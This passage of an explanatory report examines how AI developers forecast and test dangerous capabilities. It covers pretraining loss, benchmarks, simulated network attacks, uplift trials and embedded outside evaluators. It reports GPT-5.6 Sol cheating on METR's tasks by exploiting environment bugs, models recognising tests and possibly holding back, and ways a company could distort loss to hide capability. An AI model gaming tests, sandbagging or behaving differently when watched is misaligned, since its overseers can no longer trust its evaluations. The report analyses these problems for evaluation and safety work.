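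But the developer still has to know which score means danger. To work that out from data, it would need scores from past models that were dangerous and from past models that were not. Before Astra, OpenAI had not designated any model Critical in cybersecurity, so it had no example above that threshold. Forecasters have this problem the first time a model reaches any threshold, and better curves for loss or test scores don't solve it.

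A forecast is a stronger basis for starting on safeguards early, or testing a model sooner, than for deciding whether the model is safe. A developer has enough reason to prepare if the range of likely scores includes some that would be worrying. To clear a model before training, the developer would need to know that the whole range was safe, including any capabilities that reinforcement learning adds later.

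### Testing at intervals instead

Developers can rely less on forecasts if they test often enough that little can change between tests. Early safety frameworks did this by tracking effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company doubles its training computation and makes its algorithms twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in later training and tools. OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023 was stricter and called for an evaluation after every twofold increase. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase. None of these multiples follows from the mathematics.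 With the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, a fourfold increase removes about a fifth of the reducible loss (the part above E) if the developer divides the extra computation efficiently between weights and tokens. Developers need empirical evidence to tell whether a dangerous ability can appear during that reduction.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold figure but changed how it applied. It began requiring a full assessment when either a model did better on automated tests in dangerous subjects, by an amount equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The change was sensible because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without lowering its pretraining loss, and a rule that counted only pretraining progress would have missed the gains that reinforcement learning was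 about to bring.

The February 2026 rewrite replaced this schedule with the Risk Reports on all deployed models. The reports cover more of what determines the risk, including safeguards and how people use the models. The rule based on a multiple of effective compute was narrower but clearer to outsiders, because a company that had passed a fourfold increase in effective compute without running its tests had broken its promise.

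Testers can also test checkpoints during a run. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining usually understates what the finished model will be able to do, partly because the developer makes smaller weight adjustments towards the end, and the loss tends to fall noticeably as a result. The checkpoint has also had no RL, so it may fail a hacking exercise simply because it doesn't stay on task. Testers can give it some quick extra training, but they then have to guess how much more full training would add.

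Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025) describes tests on six versions of one model, from an early version with little fine-tuning to the final release. Some versions did better in biology and chemistry, others in cybersecurity or autonomous work. Abilities do not all rise together during later training, and the final version is not necessarily the most dangerous in every subject, so a developer who tests only one version may underestimate the danger in some subjects.

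Comparing the new model with the previous one takes less work. If the old model was far below a threshold and the new one is only slightly better, the new one is probably below it too. This works when the developer can measure the improvement well and the old model was tested thoroughly. Pretraining loss alone is not enough, because two models built on the same base have the same pretraining loss even if one has had much more RL. Test scores stop showing the difference between two models once both get nearly everything right. In November 2026, OpenAI argued that loss is the more durable measure.

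### Pachocki's loss figures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that pretraining creates a model's potential abilities and that prompting, fine-tuning and RL then draw them out. On this view, a developer who wants early notice of new abilities should watch the base model's loss. He also proposes that companies use this loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits.

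OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed, held-out snapshot of its own code. Pachocki said he chose these figures because the company relies on them most, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He conceded that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Private code has the advantage that other developers are unlikely to have trained on it, but predicting one company's code well is a fairly narrow skill.

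Perplexity itself is the exponential of the loss. Training software normally calculates cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms, so the conversion uses e, about 2.718. For GPT-3.5, at a log-perplexity of about 0.99, perplexity is e^0.99 ≈ 2.69. For the model at about 0.76, it is e^0.76 ≈ 2.14. Roughly speaking, the older model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.69 equally likely options, and the newer one as if among 2.14. (If the figures were base-2 logarithms, the perplexities would be 1.99 and 1.69, but the order of the models would be the same.)

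| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| a later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | unknown |

The differences look small because they are averages per token. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 adds up to 150 nats, or about 216 bits. A compression program using the newer model's predictions could store the file in about a sixth less space than one using GPT-4's, which is why Pachocki calls a language model a compressor.

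Pachocki's most striking evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. It started getting major results when it moved to a model at about 0.76, and solutions to questions that its staff mathematicians had long thought about appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He suggests that deep learning research could change just as suddenly. He expects further transformative abilities as models reach 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

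Pachocki thus predicts roughly where surprises will come, though not what they will be. This can help a company decide when to test more widely or prepare for trouble, but not whether to prepare for a biological threat or a cyberattack, which need quite different safeguards.

### Whether loss predicts abilities

The base models of GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, had nearly the same loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from further training of its base models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Some of that progress was in dangerous abilities. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose sharply between August and November 2025 while the loss of its base models stayed almost flat, so tracking loss would have given no warning of the rise.

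Pachocki could reply that later training only drew out abilities the GPT-4 base model already had. He says that GPT-4 could reason productively step by step, and that this prompted OpenAI to train reasoning models. The reply may well be true, but it makes the claim about loss hard to test, because an ability that appears three years later can be called latent and still count as predicted. For deciding on safeguards, when a model can actually do something matters more than when it had the potential.

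Pachocki, quoted by Mint, lists four weaknesses of the measure. One is that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Kaplan likewise stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover think it is plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, that ability could appear without any change in pretraining loss.

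Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which values of the loss. Pachocki concedes that this is true of his own figures. A list drawn up afterwards will always match abilities to values, because each new model has both a lower loss and new abilities. A fairer test would be for OpenAI to write down, before its next model is ready, which problems it expects the model to solve. A participant in the forum discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* raised the objection before these figures existed, arguing that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard test text of the time.

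The warning is useful even though it is vague about the ability. If the last two large falls in loss each brought abilities that surprised the people building the models, it would be rash to assume that another will bring none. But this argument rests on two or three cases, and other things improved at the same time. Mowshowitz likewise says of the mathematics results that loss and ability are plainly correlated, but that everything at OpenAI has been getting better, so it is hard to tell how much of the jump came from the base model.

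### The acceleration in 2026

Loss has also started to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a company with a model at 0.76 would enter Pachocki's window after about five months and leave it after about six. At the older rate, it would take nearly three years to enter the window.

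The prediction therefore depends on which rate continues, and OpenAI published figures for only thirteen models. In a LessWrong forum post, gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, argued that the sharp bend appeared because OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity that was already available. Greg Brockman described the model of about March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, part of the fall came from catching up, which OpenAI cannot repeat once the backlog is gone.

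Pachocki's explanation is compatible with that. According to The Free Press Journal, he attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. He also says that AI has already contributed to the design of OpenAI's latest models and that a great many new pretraining methods could follow as soon as 2027. The backlog explanation seems more likely for the acceleration so far, but it offers little reassurance about what happens if AI begins to produce the research.

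The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph could come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, noting that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. He also passes on a worry that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o.

Suppose a model's total error on a file is 900 and its tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens, so the loss is 0.90. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 longer tokens and the total error stays the same, the loss rises to 1.00, and the model looks much worse although it predicts the file equally well. If OpenAI's new tokenizer uses fewer tokens for code and the company made no correction, GPT-4o and its successors were better than they appear on the graph, and part of the flat stretch before 2026 is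 due to the change of tokenizer. That change would not explain the steep fall since February, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR analysts, nevertheless welcomed the disclosure and called perplexity a natural measure to track. Her response is compatible with Ord's, because a company can learn something from its own loss curve even if the curve is a little distorted, provided it knows when it changed the tokenizer or the data. Outsiders usually do not know this, so they need the company to publish those details too.

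### Comparing different developers

Another of the four weaknesses Pachocki lists is that developers measure loss on different text and train on different mixtures of data. Kaplan has published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, but the company with the lower loss does not necessarily have the more capable model.

Microsoft was the exception. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that the base model MAI-2 had a log-perplexity of 0.819 (a perplexity of about 2.27) on OpenAI's own evaluation data, which Microsoft used with permission. Microsoft also uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so he considers the numbers directly comparable, and he puts MAI-2 in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

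Suleyman suggests that companies with different tokenizers use bits per byte, the average error for a fixed amount of text. A company calculates it by multiplying the loss by the number of tokens per byte and dividing by ln 2. If one token covers four bytes of code on average, a loss of 0.819 is about 0.30 bits per byte. This removes most of the tokenizer problem, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use. OpenAI's code would favour whoever had trained on the most similar code, and a public text would soon end up in every company's training data.

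PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers have pointed out that a low loss does not guarantee correct answers, even on an agreed text. For example, two models might answer the same series of yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, so its more likely answer is always correct, and its loss is 0.51. The second gives the right answer 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth. Its loss is only 0.10, but it gets a tenth of the questions wrong, so researchers comparing the two on loss would pick the less accurate model.

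A company could also deliberately distort a model's loss once decisions depended on it. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a very capable model built never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, so its loss would be infinite and it would look hopeless. An auditor would notice that at once. It would be harder to judge a company that trained its model to predict several tokens at once, or used data that happened to raise the loss, because the company might have good technical reasons for doing so. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors examine the training methods and data, and also try to draw out abilities that the company has hidden.

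The other two weaknesses Pachocki identifies are that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go. That floor is the E in the scaling formula, and it affects how large an improvement each fall in the series represents. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.30, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 13% of the reducible loss; if it were 0.60, the same fall would remove 38%. The first case would take about 2.5 times as much computation and the second about 21 times, using the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues, which come from different text and older methods. Pachocki also says that small gains close to the floor may bring larger leaps in ability.

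Microsoft's MAI-2 may provide a better test of his main claim than any further point on OpenAI's curve. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) apparently describes the same model, which has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 80 billion of them for each token. Microsoft finished pretraining it in September, after 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia processors, and was still working on its later training in mid-October. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity. If base loss largely determines what later training can draw out, Microsoft should be able to bring MAI-2 to about the same level with similar effort. If MAI-2 ends up far weaker or far stronger at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, developers will have good reason to put less weight on loss when they decide which models to test first.

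## What test results can show, and who checks them

Once a model exists, its developer can test it directly, using anything from automated questions that take an afternoon to laboratory trials that take a summer. The more expensive tests generally come closer to measuring the harm that the thresholds describe. In all of them, a success is much easier to interpret than a failure.

### Why failures prove less than successes

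If a model breaks into a practice network even once, without human help or a leaked solution, it has shown that it can break into that network. Failures are weaker evidence. Suppose a model fails a task ten times in a row. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10, which is 35% when p is 10% and falls to 5% when p is about 26%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds less than about 26% of the time, which is not very reassuring if attackers can retry as often as they like. Testers would need 59 failures in a row to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

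Even these figures depend on the runs being a fair sample of what the model can do. The runs usually share a prompt, tools and a budget, so a model with a bad prompt might fail a thousand times for the same reason. Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities, therefore matters at least as much as the number of runs. Testers can remove refusals, improve the tools, give the model more time or train it on similar tasks. After model activity at two testing partners went beyond the intended boundaries, OpenAI (2026) explained that some outside cyber tests lower the safeguards on its models to measure their underlying ability.

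Testers can partly check whether they have tried hard enough to get a model to succeed. If they triple its budget and the score stays the same, more budget of that kind probably won't help. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the model may be failing because the budget is too small. Testers can also give the model the first half of a solution and see whether it can finish, which gives some idea of how far it is from succeeding alone. Neither check can show whether the model would do better with a technique that nobody has thought of yet.

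### Automated benchmarks

Automated benchmarks are the cheapest tests. A program gives the model a set of questions or short exercises and marks the answers, so the developer can repeat the test on every checkpoint. With good elicitation, a low score can support the conclusion that a model is far below a threshold, and a series of scores can show that one model is better than another.

A high score can't show that a model would help a real person do harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But experts wrote many of the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

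### Simulated environments

Simulated environments cost more because somebody has to build them. Testers give the model tools and a goal in an imitation of a real setting and see whether it can complete the whole task. Success is evidence that the model can do this kind of work from start to finish under the conditions the builders chose.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take people about 20 hours. AISI built it because capture-the-flag exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence.

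Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in the simulation The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes and about 26% to 88% for six. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still beat the older by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance. The results on The Last Ones are therefore fairly weak evidence that the model had improved, though the Cooling Tower result makes an improvement more likely. The exact rate matters less for a capability threshold, because even three successes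 show that the model can complete the attack. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimates of what frontier models can do.

The successes also came under favourable conditions. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, AISI said that the testers had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it network access, and that the networks were vulnerable. The result therefore doesn't show that Mythos would attack anyone unprompted or could defeat a well-defended company.

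Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 does about as well on various tests of hacking ability. That is a good reason to give both models the same rating, but it doesn't show that the rating should be low.

### Three readings of one model

METR uses a different kind of simulated work to estimate a model's time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a person would need, which may be very different from how long the model takes.

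The method has often worked well enough to support a judgement about a model. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5.

The method failed on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) found that the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results with them counted as successes and with them left out.

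The last column below illustrates the effect with an invented example in which a model tries a task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and tries to cheat five times.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval | Success rate on the invented task |
|---|---|---|---|
| as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2 of 10, or 20% |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2 of 5, or 40% |
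| as success | over 270 hours | not given | 7 of 10, or 70% |

On the invented task, the choice of rule determines whether the model's success rate is above or below 50%, and the time horizon is the task length at which that rate crosses 50%. The rule matters most for long tasks, because METR has fewer of them to average over.

None of the rules for scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it avoided. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Cheating is also some evidence of ability, since a model that finds a bug in a test environment has shown some skill at finding bugs.

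METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but METR's check depended partly on OpenAI's own measurements.

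### Expert-led attempts

In an expert-led attempt, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get something dangerous out of a model, using what they have just seen to decide what to try next. OpenAI describes its version as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a conclusion about a capability. For GPT-5, outside teams assessed areas such as long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning, and cyberattacks.

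Experts can find abilities that no one had written a test for. If they succeed at a task, that suggests a skilled person can do it with the model, but it may be hard to tell how much the model contributed. For example, a virologist who produces a workable plan in a week with the model might have needed only eight days alone. Experts may also fail because they lacked skill or time, so a failed attempt is weak evidence of safety unless they were at least as skilled and patient as a likely attacker.

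### Controlled trials with people

Researchers can measure uplift directly by randomly assigning some people to work with a model and others to work without one. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, using biology experts and students. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the model. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported "at most a mild uplift" in information about creating biological threats, too small to be conclusive. But a person who has the information must also be able to do the laboratory work.

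Hong and colleagues tested the laboratory part. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

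Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. This result doesn't show that the models were no help, because with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation from the same completion rates, a trial would need more than 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect.

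Other results were more favourable to the AI group. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers ran this analysis because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

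Together, the results suggest that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more likely to succeed. They don't rule out a modest improvement, which might still matter if many people tried. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. This supports the suspicion that benchmarks overstate how much models help novices, though some participants might have done better with more practice using them.

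The trial comes closer than any benchmark to testing for OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which concerns novices. But it did not test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and it tested each task separately. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate, partly because both models and people's skill in using them are improving.

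### What weakens the evidence

Even a good test becomes less useful as models improve. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have saturated AISI's test environment, meaning they do too well for it to measure how capable they are. A saturated test can still show that a model is strong, but not that it is only slightly better than its predecessor.

Test scores can also mislead if the questions and answers were in the training data. The model may remember a solution it could not have worked out, so one success no longer shows an ability. This matters less when a developer wants to rule out an ability, since a model that fails even after seeing the answers is probably weak. The usual remedy is to keep the test private, but then outsiders can't judge how good it is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside check of part of Anthropic's February 2026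 Risk Report, notes that the section relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, citing The Guardian, reports that in Anthropic's safety analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, the model showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated system. A model may behave better when it knows it is being tested, so the problem is most serious for tests of behaviour. It can also affect tests of capability if the model holds back. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. METR also said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

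Tests of behaviour were already being criticised in July 2025, when an AISI report faulted many studies of scheming (a model secretly working against its developer's intentions) for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, as Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes. Some researchers defend dramatic demonstrations as a way to find out what is possible. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats the result as an estimate of how often the behaviour will happen. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to generalise results beyond the specific setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that tests of systems with several agents have still more sources of variation.

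Time for testing is often short as well. The novice trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and the results came out six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the last session. Developers are unlikely to hold back every model long enough for such a trial, so the evidence closest to real harm will usually be about an older model.

Outside experts can be just as rushed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood at first had two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

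### Outside testers

An obvious objection is that developers evaluate their own models. A company that wants to release a model can get a convenient result without falsifying anything. Weak elicitation produces low scores, so the company only has to stop elicitation a little early, and its staff may sincerely believe they have done enough.

One reply to the objection is that outsiders test the models too. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that check how the developer ran its own tests from those that apply independent methods. The second kind answers the objection better, since a fresh team may find an ability that the developer missed. AISI, which has no product to sell, ran its own attack simulations on models from two competing companies.

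For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, another version without the usual restrictions, and access to the model's unedited reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

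### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to put independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator. An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training and talk to the people making decisions, so a company should find it harder to show the evaluator only favourable evidence.

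Much of the argument since then has been about who controls publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

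On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR had started receiving employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The article also says that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

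OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four organisations. The table shows what the evaluators at both companies are examining.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | risks, incidents and company practices | no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | needs approval to publish |
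| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | models, their alignment and their safeguards | early stage, with limited access |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR | OpenAI | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
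| Goodfire | OpenAI | the internal workings of models during training | works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has so far come closer to the promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes OpenAI's choice of organisations but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's. He points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The projects also concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so none seems designed to check whether OpenAI was right about a capability threshold. SecureBio's review at Anthropic covers dangerous capabilities, but SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access.

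Evaluators at OpenAI have some protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo explain publicly what limited its work. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that something is missing, but not how serious it was.

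Employees also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

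Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a further difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but its first embedded evaluator was Faculty, whose owner, Accenture, has other financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its evaluations. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they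 assess. That seems right, although small nonprofits without such ties would need another source of money to work on this scale.

### Audits required by law

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators, though laws are starting to limit some of that choice. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a published safety framework but no independent audit. Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028.

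A company can't decline a compulsory audit or end it when the questions become awkward. How much the audit reveals about dangerous capabilities depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor could confirm from the company's records that staff ran a test ten times and that the model failed every time. To judge whether the staff had tried hard enough to get the model to pass, the auditor would also need access to the model and people who know how to test it.

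## The argument that a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

Because failed tests prove so little, a developer often finishes testing without knowing whether its model has reached a threshold, and it still has to choose the safeguards. Since 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have settled several such cases by treating the model as dangerous. Their reasoning comes down to this argument:

1. A model at the threshold could contribute to severe harm.
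2. The evidence no longer excludes the possibility that this model has reached the threshold.
3. Wrongly assuming that the model is below the threshold would cost more than wrongly assuming that it is above.
4. The developer should therefore treat the model as above the threshold.

The first premise is built into the thresholds, since companies set them at abilities that could lead to severe harm. The second can become true because the model has improved or because the tests have become too easy to be informative. Taken literally, the second premise is always true, because no number of failed attempts by the model completely rules out an ability. It therefore has to mean that the probability that the model has the ability is too high to ignore, and what counts as too high depends on the third premise.

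Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, M the average cost of wrongly treating it as safe, and F the cost of wrongly treating it as dangerous. Precaution is the cheaper choice when pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

These figures are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $50 million in computing, lost sales and users' wasted time, and releasing a model over the threshold without safeguards would add a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $950 billion disaster, an average cost of $950 million. The tipping point is then 50 / (50 + 950), or 5%. A company that saw a 10% chance that its model was over the threshold should apply the safeguards, even though it would be 90% sure that they were unnecessary.

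M should include only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they prevented half the harm, M would be $475 million and the tipping point would rise to about 9.5%. Precaution can't justify safeguards that don't work. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no figures for p, M or F when they announced the verdicts below, so outsiders have to infer from the cases how much doubt is enough to justify safeguards.

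### Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which strengthen security for the model's weights and use classifiers to block help with CBRN weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required stronger protections for any model that it had not shown to be far enough below a threshold.

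The most direct evidence was an uplift trial. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using a Claude model without safeguards. Their scores averaged 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports this trial and a range of other biology tests, after which the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Jared Kaplan told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that biosecurity experts had graded the trials, and that performance with Opus 4 was "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models.

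Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on the same day without ASL-3 protections, so its tests did distinguish between the two models. But writing a good plan is much easier than making a weapon. When Hong and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory that summer, those with AI were no more likely to complete the central tasks than those without it. The planning trial is good evidence that Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger, but much weaker evidence that the danger was real.

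Anthropic's second reason was that it wanted to test and refine the protections before it needed them. This practice would have been useful even if Opus 4 was harmless, so a false alarm would have wasted less effort.

OpenAI used the same argument in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with a browser and other tools. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Part of its evidence came from questions about virology and laboratory troubleshooting. The leading models already did too well on these questions for a developer to rule out the danger easily.

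In February 2026 OpenAI extended the argument to cybersecurity. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in that area, again as a precaution, and this was the first of its models to be treated that way. OpenAI's models were already good at capture-the-flag exercises, so the exercises could do little to show that a newer model was weak. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company has since retired both tests it used to assess High capability, its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, because they are saturated.

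### How Astra went from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

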